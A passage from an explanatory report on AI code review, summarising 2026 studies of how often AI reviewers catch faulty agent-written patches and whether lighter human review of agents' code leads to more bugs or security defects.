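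Independent tests also miss some faults. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified pairs reported problems in real software with tests that people screened for fairness. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that of 14,446 agent-written patches (proposed code changes) that passed those tests, a stronger set of tests rejected 2,682, or 18.6%.

### How many faulty patches do AI reviewers catch?

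Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on such cases, using 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the benchmark's original tests. After checking the patches against the stronger tests and the official fixes, the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that affects how much work a model does before answering. The reviewers could read the whole project, run commands and write their own tests, but could not access the internet or the official fix.

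| Model | Wrong patches accepted at low / medium / high effort | Correct patches rejected at low / medium / high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% / 47% / 45% | 6% / 6% / 6% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% / 60% / 49% | 6% / 9% / 9% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% / 64% / 51% | 6% / 20% / 11% |

Every model did better with more effort, although Sonnet's improvement narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance. Opus gained little beyond medium effort, and even at high effort it caught only 30 of the 55 wrong patches.

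The benefit of AI review depends on how many patches are faulty. If 167 of every 1,000 are wrong, roughly the rate among Django patches that passed the benchmark's tests, Opus at high effort would reject 91 of them, along with 48 of the 833 correct patches. Correct patches would rise from 83% to 91% of those accepted. That is worthwhile at about 12 cents per review, but a team that merged everything Opus accepted would still merge 76 faulty patches.

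The true miss rate may be lower, because the stronger tests sometimes check for behaviour that the original problem report didn't require. A language model judged that the report clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches, and did not require it for 32. Opus at high effort accepted 8 of the other 23, or 35%. It accepted one of the six clear cases, but six is too few for a reliable rate. Shen and colleagues also corrected 11 of the 90 labels after the reviews. Under the original labels, Opus at high effort accepted 55% of the wrong patches.

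The reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times across all models and settings, but in 111 of those cases their written feedback described the defect that made the patch wrong. In those cases they detected the defect but misjudged it, possibly because they thought it lay outside the request. A team that uses only the pass-or-fail verdict loses this feedback, which a person could read to decide whether the defect matters.

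Opus may also have judged some patches from memory. Given only the problem reports and no code, it reproduced 67% of the lines in the official fixes, not counting lines that already appeared in the reports. At high effort, it accepted 57% of wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix and 31% when it could recall only part. It may have approved patches that resembled the fix it remembered without checking them closely enough, or the patches with familiar fixes may have been harder to judge. Results from well-known public projects may therefore not carry over to a company's private code.

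### What do speed and comments say about AI review?

Data from real projects show how AI reviewers affect the review process, but give little direct evidence of which faults those reviewers catch. In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 open-source projects. They divided each project's history into three eras: first reviews without generative AI, then reviews with language models that commented on the code changes, and finally reviews with agents that could also look up project context and run tools.

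Zhong and colleagues measured speed as days from opening a pull request to the final decision, per thousand changed lines. Projects that adopted AI review gradually fell from 8.5 days before AI to 6.0 in the agent era. Projects that moved quickly to agent reviewers fell from 10.4 to 5.9. Projects that had adopted the earlier language-model reviewers heavily showed no significant change.

Part of the improvement could come from larger pull requests, because Zhong and colleagues found that reviews involving agents tended to have larger changes. A two-day decision is 10 days per thousand lines for a 200-line change and 5 days for a 400-line change, although the author waits just as long.

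The researchers counted six possible signs of poor review, or "review smells", such as a missing description, more than 500 changed lines, or one reviewer handling at least half of an author's pull requests. Most reviews that involved AI had more smells than reviews by people alone. The main cause was relying repeatedly on the same reviewer, which affected 16% of pull requests reviewed only by people, 60% of those involving language-model reviewers and 53% of those involving agents.

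This is weak evidence that AI reviewers miss more faults, because a project that uses one AI reviewer for every pull request will trigger this warning however good the reviewer is. The other smells did not show the same pattern. Relying repeatedly on one reviewer still matters, because the kinds of fault it tends to miss can go unnoticed across the whole project.

AI review comments can also be of little use. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, which found lower merge rates for pull requests reviewed only by AI tools, examined the comments on 98 such pull requests that projects closed without merging. It counted a comment as useful if it raised an important problem, such as a crash, a security fault or a design flaw. In 60% of the pull requests, at most 30% of the comments were useful.

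These figures can't show that unhelpful comments caused the projects to abandon the changes, because there was no similar count for merged pull requests. Some of the tools, including the one that reviewed the most pull requests in the sample, were conventional scanners that look for known patterns. The share of useful comments also doesn't measure the share of faults caught. For example, if a reviewer leaves one accurate comment and misses nine other faults, all of its comments are useful but it has caught only 10% of the faults.

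Unhelpful comments can still reduce the number of faults found if people stop reading review comments. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* cites a large analysis in which developers acted on 60% of comments from people, but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from AI tools.

### When do two reviewers catch more than one?

A second reviewer helps only by catching faults that the first misses. If a program contains 100 faults and two reviewers each catch 60, together they catch 120 minus the number that both catch.

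| Relationship between their misses | Both catch | At least one catches |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 84 |
| Partly shared | 48 | 72 |
| Identical | 60 | 60 |

Suppose two reviewers each catch 60 of the 100 faults in a piece of code. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 60% of the 40 faults the first missed, which brings the total to 84. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second review adds nothing. Reviewers with complementary strengths could catch more than 84, and they would catch all 100 if both caught only 20 of the same faults.

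Blocking a change whenever either reviewer objects also increases false alarms. If each reviewer independently rejects 10% of sound changes, together they will reject 19%.

In the experiment on Django patches, two AI reviewers stopped mostly the same wrong patches. Opus at medium effort stopped 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort stopped 27, with 22 in common. Together they stopped 34, or 62%. That total is closer to the 29 they would have stopped with complete overlap than to the roughly 42 expected from independent reviewers with the same individual rates.

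A shared model family is one possible reason, but some patches are also harder for any reviewer. Shen and colleagues found that differences between patches explained 56% of the variation in what the reviewers caught, compared with 5% for the choice of model and effort. Overly strict tests would produce the same pattern, since two good reviewers would both accept a patch that did everything the problem report asked but failed the tests. Reviews of the same patches by another company's model would help separate these explanations.

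### Can a model review its own code?

A reviewer built on the same model as the author may be closer to the 60% case than the 84% case. It learned from the same examples, so it may miss the same faulty patterns. It may also interpret an ambiguous request the same way and choose the same test inputs. If it reads the author's explanation before the code, it can pick up a mistaken assumption. The author may already have corrected the faults that the model detects easily, so more of the remaining faults would be hard for the reviewer to find.

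A model can still recognise its own mistakes when it reviews code it wrote earlier. Blain and Noiseux mathematically proved that 89 pieces of code written by five language models contained a vulnerability, then gave each model its own code to review. The models recognised 70 of the 89 vulnerabilities, or 79%. Mistral Large found all 17 of its own, while GPT-4o found 12 of 18.

The 79% probably overstates how well self-review works in practice. Blain and Noiseux asked the models specifically to look for security vulnerabilities, and every piece of code contained one, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100%. An ordinary reviewer has to find many kinds of fault without rejecting too much sound code. The models are old, though, so newer ones may do better.

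The experiment also doesn't show whether another model would have caught more. Researchers could test this by having every model review its own code and the other models' code, mixing faulty and sound examples. If models regularly did worse on their own faults than on equally difficult faults from others, that would be direct evidence of shared blind spots. Using a reviewer from another company may not remove them all, since all seven models in Blain and Noiseux's main test produced the unsafe memory calculation.

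A team can make an AI reviewer more independent by starting it in a new conversation with the original request but not the author's explanation. The team can also use a different model and ask for specific checks, such as how the code behaves at the limits of each input. These steps make sense given how shared errors arise, but the experiments don't show how much each one helps.

Adding a person doesn't guarantee an independent review either. Zhong and colleagues looked at pull requests where an agent began the review or several agents took part. In 75% to 95% of them, the agents inspected and summarised the change, and a person then replied with one short comment. In one, the person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the change. Reviewers are more likely to catch faults the AI missed if they inspect the risky parts before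 reading its comments.

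## Does lighter review lead to more bugs?

Nobody has measured how many bugs lighter review of AI-written code causes. At the one company researchers have followed in detail, human review became lighter as agents took over most of the coding, but the share of changes that engineers had to undo did not rise. Studies of public projects have reached conflicting results on whether agents' changes cause more bugs than people's. Most of this evidence compares code by who wrote it, not by how carefully someone reviewed it.

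### Why the cause is hard to isolate

To tell whether lighter review leads to more bugs, researchers would need to compare the same change under lighter and more careful review, but they see each change only with the review it got. Reviewers tend to approve simple edits quickly and study risky ones, so carefully reviewed changes can have more bugs even if the review prevented many. Projects, authors and agents also differ in ways that affect both review and quality. Studies can count only the bugs that someone has found and recorded, and a bug may stay hidden for months.

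In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent-written pull requests from popular public projects and looked for later pull requests that corrected them. Across all projects, the changes that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. When the researchers compared changes within the same project and adjusted for the number of files, the pattern reversed. A change with ten times as many review items had 2.4 times the odds of needing a fix.

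An invented example with two projects shows how both results can be true. The figures are the changes that later needed a fix.

| | Much discussion | Little discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Project A | 32 of 800 (4%) | 4 of 200 (2%) |
| Project B | 24 of 200 (12%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |
| Both | 56 of 1,000 (5.6%) | 68 of 1,000 (6.8%) |

In each project, reviewers comment most on troublesome code, so the heavily discussed changes need more fixes. But reviewers in Project A discuss most changes, and that project has fewer bugs overall, so discussion appears to reduce bugs in the combined figures. Neither comparison measures the effect of review, because the 12% in Project B might have been 20% without the discussion.

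An ideal experiment would randomly assign agent-written changes that had passed their tests to a full human review, a quick approval or an AI review alone. Each change would be assigned after its author had submitted it, so that no author could prepare a change less carefully because it would get a lighter review. People who didn't know which review each change had received would then trace bugs back to the changes for at least several months. A company could leave out changes to its most sensitive systems.

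Such an experiment would have to be large, because most changes cause no known bug. If 4% of fully reviewed changes later needed a fix, the experiment would need about 6,700 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 5%. A mid-sized company can merge that many in a month or two.

### Evidence from human-written code

Before coding agents existed, researchers looked for a link between code review and bugs in the histories of large projects. In *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2014) studied two releases of Qt, a framework for building applications, and one release each of the graphics and imaging toolkits VTK and ITK. They counted the defects that developers fixed in each component (a folder of code) during the six months after a release. Their statistical models adjusted for other factors known to predict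 defects, such as a component's size, its earlier defects and its number of occasional contributors.

Components in which people had reviewed a larger share of changes tended to have fewer defects, but the link was statistically significant in only two of the four releases. In Qt 5.0, the model predicted at least one defect in a typical component when people had reviewed less than 60% of its changes, and at least two when they had reviewed less than 6%. The researchers rounded every positive fraction up to the next whole number, so these predictions are less definite than they sound.

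Participation in reviews mattered too. Among components whose changes were all reviewed, those with more changes that no one discussed had more defects in all three releases with enough data. In Qt 5.0, the model predicted five defects for a component if at least 84% of its changes were approved only by the people who wrote them. *An empirical study of the impact of modern code review practices*, an extended version of this work, also links defects to reviewers' expertise in the code they review.

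The simple counts behind the coverage result don't match the adjusted models. In Qt 5.0, 18% of fully reviewed components had a defect, compared with 23% of the rest. In Qt 5.1, the gap was much wider, at 11% and 35%. A direct comparison of the two groups found a significant difference only in Qt 5.1, but the adjusted models found a significant link only in Qt 5.0. Some of the worst components in Qt 5.0 belonged to a subsystem that was developed in an experimental area with lax review rules. New, experimental code might well have had more bugs under any rules.

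*Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) repeated the extended analysis on Qt and applied it to Google's Chrome browser. The link between review and defects varied from release to release and depended on which other variables the researchers included. Removing every measure of review from the Qt models reduced the variation in defects they explained only from 62% to 61% in one release and from 66% to 64% in the other. Earlier defects, size and authorship were much better predictors. A further analysis found only indirect links between review and defects. For example, undiscussed changes were more common in files that already had a history of defects.

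This replication weakens the claim that measures such as the number of comments can predict bugs, but it doesn't show that review is useless. Chrome required a review of every change, and most Qt components had full coverage, so neither project could show what happens when most changes go unreviewed. The developers also presumably understood the code they had written, whereas a person who directs an agent may not understand the code it writes.

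### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized business software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

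The company reached its target in the tenth month. He and his colleagues estimate that developers' own use of AI raised their output about 1.5 times, and they can't tell how much of the remaining growth came from AI. The typical pull request also grew, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces.

| | Before the mandate | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
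| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written | almost none | about 90% |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the load per reviewer doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. Automated review overtook human review within months of the mandate. Towards the end, the company also began to let some pull requests through with an AI review and automatic approval.

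The number of pull requests with no recorded human review grew faster than their share, because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the mandate, the company had about 310 by April 2026. If the shares in the table apply to those totals, the number with no recorded human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to 99, while the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to 65.

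Careful review remained slow. The slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with 63 hours before volume took off. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through this kind of review. AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merge. They drew about 9% more human comments but no more rounds of revision, which suggests that the extra time went into judging the changes rather than fixing them.

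### Did quality fall?

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, gave no sign of a sudden decline in code quality. They became a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests, and individual developers' revert share did not rise when they adopted AI. But the number of reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8. With that growth, a team that had 10 reverts in 1,000 pull requests would have 14 in 1,800, which is a lower revert rate but 40% more changes to undo.

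In the study, AI-labelled pull requests were also 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier changes. This may only mean that engineers usually carry out reverts by hand. The figure doesn't measure how often AI-labelled pull requests were themselves later undone.

Bug fixes grew faster than other work. At the usage levels of April 2026, the study's model implies 2.6 times as many bug-fix pull requests per developer, which would raise their share of all pull requests from about 14% to about 20%. The extra fixes may have repaired new AI-written code, or developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs. He and colleagues had no access to the company's bug tracker, so they can't separate these explanations. They also sorted pull requests largely by title, so part of the measured increase may come from AI tools titling the same work differently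 from people.

To find out if AI-written changes created extra repair work, He and colleagues checked whether the author of a merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of the merge. They compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. A fix followed the AI-labelled ones 5.3 percentage points more often.

The increase in fixes may not mean the code was worse, because a developer in a busy week opens more pull requests of every kind, including fixes unrelated to the earlier change. The researchers therefore ran a placebo test, repeating the comparison with new features, which faulty code shouldn't increase. New features followed AI-labelled pull requests 4.8 points more often, almost the same increase as for fixes. The estimated excess of fixes over features was 0.3 points, well within chance (p = 0.78),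 and 0.6 points after 14 days, also within chance.

The test can't rule out a modest effect, because its p-value implies a margin of error of roughly two points either way. It also counts only fixes by the original author, and it can't link a fix to the code that needed it because there is no data on which files changed. A fix followed 45.5% of all pull requests within a week, and most of those fixes were probably unrelated to the pull request they followed.

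More importantly, the test compares AI-labelled code with other code, not light review with careful review. After adjustment, both kinds of pull request were about equally likely to get a human review, and automated review spread to both at the same time. The placebo test therefore offers some reassurance about AI authorship under the company's new review process, but it can't show whether bugs would have been rarer under the old one.

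### Do agents' changes cause more bugs in public projects?

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues linked fixes to changes more precisely and did find a difference. They looked for fixes within 30 days that edited at least one of the same files, then had a language model judge whether each one corrected the earlier change. This step mattered because only 203 of the 1,032 agent-written changes with a possible fix turned out to have a real one. In a check by one of the researchers, 90% of the fixes the model identified were genuine.

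Over the same period, 3.7% of agent-written changes and 2.3% of human-written ones needed a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent-written changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). About half of the fixes came in the first week. The overall gap is only 1.4 percentage points, so the company's placebo test could easily have missed a difference of this size.

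The higher odds may partly reflect the work that people gave to agents, because this comparison did not adjust for the type or size of the change. Agents also make repairs quick and easy, so developers may now fix small faults they once tolerated, which would add to the number of fixes a study counts.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found a more favourable result for agents. They compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with 2,275 merged human-written ones from the same Python projects and periods. For each project, they divided the time between the first and last agent-written pull request into four stages. In every stage, the agent-written pull requests were less likely to contain a commit that introduced a bug someone later fixed. The difference was statistically significant only in the last stage, and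 even there it was very small.

To find these commits, the researchers used SZZ, a method that looks for commits with words such as "bug" or "fix" in their messages, then flags the earlier commits that last changed the same lines. It makes many mistakes, because a fix may also tidy up harmless lines, or add a missing check without changing the faulty code. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite an evaluation of their tool in which only 39% of the commits it flagged had introduced a bug, and it found 67% of the commits that had.

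Errors on this scale can hide a real difference. Suppose 60 of 1,000 human-written changes and 90 of 1,000 agent-written changes cause bugs, and the tool wrongly blames another 80 in each group. If it finds 67% of the real cases, it will report about 120 human-written changes and 140 agent-written ones. The study would then show agent-written changes causing bugs 17% more often, when the real difference is 50%.

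The samples were also matched by project and date, but not by task. Agents most often worked on documentation, dependencies and tests, which may be less likely to cause bugs than new features. The verified fixes are therefore better evidence of how often merged code needs repair, although they come from the first half of 2025 and today's agents may do better. Neither comparison shows whether more careful review would have prevented the bugs.

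People can also mistake the size of a change for its quality. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) used SonarQube, a program that looks for possible defects without running the code, to compare projects before and after merging 1,210 agent-written bug fixes. About 16% of the fixes introduced new findings. Most findings concerned code that would be hard to maintain, such as repeated text or overly complex functions. Only 48 of the 1,190 findings were classed as bugs.

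Codex averaged 0.5 findings per fix and Cursor averaged 8.3, but 233 of Cursor's 331 findings came from a single pull request. When Cynthia and colleagues counted findings per thousand changed lines, the differences between agents were no longer statistically significant, although Cursor's typical rate remained higher. The study had no human comparison group, so it can't show whether people would have introduced fewer problems. The effect of adjusting for size does show why any study of light review has to do the same, since larger changes offer more places for a fault and may also receive less attention per line.

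### What a flat revert rate can mean

The company's flat revert rate may mean the code was good. Models improved during the study, and AI-labelled pull requests merged about as often as others and needed no extra rounds of revision. But the company controlled the label, which may have gone to safer changes. A steady merge rate is also weak evidence of quality when review has become more lenient.

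Tests and AI reviewers may also have caught the faults that people no longer looked for. This is plausible because automated review reached 84% of pull requests. In the experiment on Django patches described earlier, the best AI reviewer stopped just over half of the faulty changes that had passed their tests. He et al. had no records of what the company's automated checks caught. If the checks caught most of those faults, the flat rate would support replacing some human review with automated checks, but not removing review altogether.

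The damage may be slow to appear. The share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, and the data end in April 2026, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old. Code that is merely awkward to change will not lead to a revert, but it will make later work slower and more error-prone.

The most directly supported explanation is that reverts are too coarse a measure. Engineers revert a change when it is so clearly broken that undoing it is easier than repairing it. They repair many other faults instead, and bug fixes at the company grew much faster than reverts. The data also leave out service failures and customer complaints. The study of Cursor's customers described earlier, which found more merges but no significant change in reverts, has the same weakness.

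The flat revert rate is still useful evidence that lighter human review did not quickly lead to many changes so bad that engineers had to remove them, at least at this company, which had generous AI budgets and many new repositories. It is weak evidence about subtler bugs.

### Could the cost come later, through lost understanding?

Reviewing code also teaches the reviewer how the software works. "Comprehension debt" refers to the earlier concern that developers who stop reading code lose their understanding of the system. This loss causes no immediate failure, so any harm comes later. Agarwal and colleagues treat the idea as a hypothesis for other researchers to test, because online discussions reveal developers' fears but can't establish whether they have lost knowledge.

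Direct evidence is thin and mixed. He et al. cite Martin-Lopez et al. (2026), who found that AI-generated code weakens developers' understanding and sense of ownership. He et al. also cite a controlled experiment by Borg et al. (2026), in which code written with AI was no harder for other developers to build on later. The two results are compatible because code can be easy for a newcomer to work with even if its original author understands it poorly.

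Engineers may no longer regain lost knowledge of the code by fixing it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, of the verified fixes to agents' changes, the agent that made the change opened 69.6% and people opened 27.4%. Agents wrote every commit in 76.4% of the fixes that agents opened, excluding those from Codex, whose commits carry no reliable marker. An engineer who tracks down a fault by hand usually learns more about that part of the program, while one who asks an agent for the fix may learn just as much from reading it, or nothing.

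In older projects, experienced colleagues often took over code when its author left. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues point out that this depends on someone having gained experience with the code while the author was active. If an agent both writes and repairs the code, there may be no such person when the company stops using that model. Later reviews could then be weaker, if reviewers' expertise matters as much as McIntosh's extended study suggests.

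How much this matters depends on whether agents can keep repairing the code they write. If they can, a team may manage with less detailed knowledge of it, much as most programmers never read the code of the database they use. Otherwise, the team will struggle most with the hardest faults, when it most needs someone who understands the system.

Researchers could measure that effect by going back to the randomly assigned changes some months after the merge. They would ask the responsible developers to diagnose a fault in code that the team had either reviewed in full or approved quickly, and time them with and without an agent. If quick approval slowed developers down only when they worked without an agent, the team would have become dependent on the tool but could still maintain its software. If it slowed them down in both cases, slower repairs would use up some of the time saved on review.

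## Does lighter review lead to more security defects?

Lighter review may lead to more security defects, but researchers have not compared the security of similar AI-written changes after light and careful review. They have mostly used automated scanners to compare agents' code with people's, and the results range from fewer warnings in agents' code to nearly four times as many. Ordinary review may also do little to stop insecure changes. In one collection of security-related pull requests, excluding those still open, projects merged 64% of those that introduced a new warning and 61% of the rest.

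### Why working code can be insecure

A security defect may stay hidden for years because the program misbehaves only when someone gives it input chosen to cause harm, whereas an ordinary bug often shows up in normal use.

Suppose an online shop lets customers look up their orders by email address. An agent writes a line that builds a database query from whatever the customer typed:

```
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
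```

If Ana types her address, the shop shows Ana's orders, and a test that checks this passes. An attacker types `' OR '1'='1` instead. The first quotation mark ends the email address early, so the database reads the rest as part of the query:

```
SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '' OR '1'='1'
```

Because '1' always equals '1', the condition is true for every order, and the attacker sees them all. Programmers call this SQL injection, after the language of the query. The usual fix is to put a placeholder in the query and send the email address separately, so the database never runs it as an instruction.

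A reviewer has to notice that the email address comes from a stranger and that the program joins it directly to the query. The diff may not show where the address comes from, since the code that reads the form can be in another file. Running the program won't expose the fault either unless the reviewer thinks to enter something malicious. Baumann and colleagues give a similar example from SWE-chat, in which an agent inserted user-controlled text into a shell command, so an attacker could have added a second command that deleted files.

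Reviewers missed security defects long before agents wrote code. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) identified 239 security defects that escaped review in Chromium OS, an operating system project that requires review of every change. Review still seems to help. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that Thompson and Wagner found fewer security issues in projects where people reviewed more of the changes and discussed them more. As with the older research on ordinary bugs, projects that review more may also be more careful in other ways.

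### Security findings by coding mode

Baumann and colleagues searched the SWE-chat commits with Semgrep, a program that looks for known risky patterns in code without running it. To avoid attributing existing problems to a commit, they scanned each project before and after the commit and kept only the findings in files it had changed. They counted a finding as introduced if it appeared only in the second scan, and as fixed if it appeared only in the first.

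Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for collaborative commits and 0.12 for human-only ones. For a change of 10,000 lines, the rates work out as follows:

| Coding mode | Findings introduced | Findings fixed | Net increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Collaborative | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Vibe coding | 4.7 | 0.8 | 3.9 |

The security defect rate for vibe coding is about 3.8 times the human-only rate. The rate for collaborative commits is close to the human-only rate, and the two are practically equal after subtracting fixes.

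An attacker could not directly exploit many of these findings. One rule produced 33% of them. It flags project automation that refers to third-party software by a version label, which the software's owner could later point at different code. This risk is real but much less direct than an SQL injection vulnerability. Another 13% came from JavaScript code that builds file paths from unchecked text. The published breakdown combines all three modes, so the extra findings in vibe coding could be mostly minor or mostly serious.

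The vibe coding rate is also based on a small share of the code. The rate across all commits is 0.13, barely above the human-only rate, so vibe-coded commits can contain at most about 6% of the added lines, even allowing for rounding. Vibe coding accounts for 41% of sessions. With so little code, a few projects with unusual habits could shift the rate. The human-only commits must contain a huge number of lines, and if many of these are data or copied files with little for Semgrep to match, the human-only rate will look low.

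The main limitation for the question of review is that the modes classify code by who wrote it, not who read it. Code that a person wrote alone may not have been read by anyone else, and people pushed back about equally often in all three modes. The gap therefore can't be attributed to a lack of review. Agents' coding habits or the kind of work could explain it. For example, people may use vibe coding more often to start new projects, which need new automation files and so trigger the most common rule.

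### A comparison of five agents

Another large study, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), found fewer security warnings in agents' work. It analysed 37,623 pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025. Five agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened the other 4,027 in some of the same projects. Kraishan searched the added lines for text patterns that suggest eight kinds of weakness, such as a password written into the code or a query assembled from pieces of text. He calls a match a "security smell" because a pattern alone can't confirm that an attacker could exploit the code.

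The search covered the 8,933 pull requests that added Python, JavaScript or TypeScript code. At least one smell appeared in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of people's, an odds ratio of 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.85). Most of the difference came from passwords and other credentials in the code (0.9% for agents, 2.2% for people) and from commands that run text as code (0.2% for agents, 0.8% for people).

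Smells appeared in 1.6% of Cursor's pull requests, 2.5% of Codex's and 9.5% of Claude Code's. Claude Code's pull requests were far larger, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for people, so each had many more places for a smell to appear. Per line, the difference between each agent and people was negligible.

Kraishan also looked for reverts within 90 days of the merge.

| Author | Merged pull requests checked | Reverted | Odds compared with people |
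|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 0.50 |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 0.90 |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1.00 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 1.10 |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 1.31 |

The revert rate for people was 11.5%, and only Codex and Devin differed from it significantly. To find reverts, Kraishan took the file that each pull request had changed most and searched the messages of later commits to it for mentions of a revert. A commit found this way may have undone somebody else's change to the same file, so the percentages are probably too high, especially for files that change often.

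Codex's low revert rate may also reflect where people used it. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), which uses the same 33,596 agent-written pull requests, reports that 8,913 of them came from one project. No agent except Codex opened that many in total, so Codex probably wrote most of that project's pull requests, and the project's practices may have a large effect on Codex's revert rate. Reverts are also a poor measure of security, because developers have no reason to revert code over a vulnerability that nobody has noticed.

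### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies disagree less than they appear to, because they examined different code and counted different things. A third of SWE-chat's findings came from a rule about automation files, which Kraishan's search did not cover. The studies also covered a different mix of agents. Claude Code accounts for 69% of SWE-chat sessions but only 3% of the agent-written pull requests that Kraishan searched, where it was the only agent with clearly more smells than people. Codex wrote 59% of those pull requests, but the favourable result doesn't depend on Codex alone. The other four agents together had smells in about 3.5% of their pull requests, compared with 4.6% for people.

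A third study, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026), helps to reconcile them. Xia and Miller scanned commits in the 182 repositories whose code survival this report discussed earlier. Like Baumann and colleagues, they ran Semgrep before and after each commit, but they also adjusted for differences between projects and file types.

| | Kraishan | Xia and Miller | Baumann and colleagues |
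|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2024 to July 2025 | May 2025 to May 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Code | Pull requests in projects with over 100 stars | Commits in 182 active projects | Commits from volunteers' logged sessions |
| Method | Text patterns for eight weaknesses | Semgrep | Semgrep |
| What is compared | Odds that a pull request contains any smell | Findings per changed line | Findings per added line |
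| Agents compared with people | 0.63 times | 1.14 times | 3.8 times (vibe coding), 1.2 times (collaborative) |

In Xia and Miller's data, agents introduced 14% more findings per line than people, and 51% more findings at Semgrep's highest severity level. Both differences were statistically significant. This is the fairest of the three comparisons. Its modest overall gap suggests that much of the gap in SWE-chat comes from differences between projects and tasks, though the gap in severe findings is more worrying.

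The ratios rise from the earliest study to the latest, but they measure different things, so they don't show that agents' code became less secure over time. All three studies can also misclassify code involving AI as human-written, which would make agents and people look more alike.

### Do reviewers stop insecure changes?

Xia and Miller come closest to linking skipped review to later problems. For each project, they compared the rate at which later commits changed or removed agents' lines with the rate for people's lines. The ratio of the two rates was about 6% higher for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. A project that skipped review for half of its pull requests would therefore have a ratio about 25% higher than one that skipped it for a tenth.

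That result covers all maintenance, including new features, so it is only indirect evidence about security. It was also barely statistically significant, and the model's six project characteristics together explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Teams that skip review may also skip other safeguards.

Another way to look for an effect of review is to examine the changes that pass it. Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026), in *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, scanned agents' refactoring work with Bandit, a security scanner for Python. Of 322 merged pull requests, 27 (8%) introduced new findings. In a spot-check, the researchers found that projects had merged some such changes with no visible security check or discussion among reviewers, but they don't say how many.

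Most of the findings were risky habits rather than serious flaws. The most common was Python's "assert" statement, which stops a program if a condition is false. Python can skip these statements when run in optimised mode, so a security check written this way may not run. All 27 pull requests also removed at least one older finding, so a reviewer who read them may reasonably have decided they were worth merging.

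In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) examined 675 pull requests in which agents worked on security, for example by fixing a vulnerability. Semgrep reported at least one new finding in 104 of them (15.4%). Merged pull requests introduced new findings slightly more often than rejected ones, even though reviewers had good reason to look for security problems in these changes.

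| Outcome | Pull requests | With a new finding |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 354 | 51 (14.4%) |
| Closed without merging | 219 | 29 (13.2%) |
| Still open | 102 | 24 (23.5%) |

If reviewers had reliably noticed these problems and rejected the changes, findings would be much more common among the rejected pull requests. But many rejections had little to do with the code. Projects gave no explanation for 38.8% of them and closed 12.3% for inactivity. Reviewers may also have recognised some findings as false alarms. The most common type, 36% of findings, was a text-matching pattern that certain inputs can make extremely slow. An attacker could use this to overload a public website, but it may be harmless in a tool used only by its developers.

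Reviewers seem to treat security work differently. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, projects typically took 3.9 hours to close agents' security-related pull requests, compared with about 7 minutes for agents' other pull requests. The security-related pull requests drew more than twice as many comments, and projects merged 61.5% of them, compared with 77.3% of the rest.

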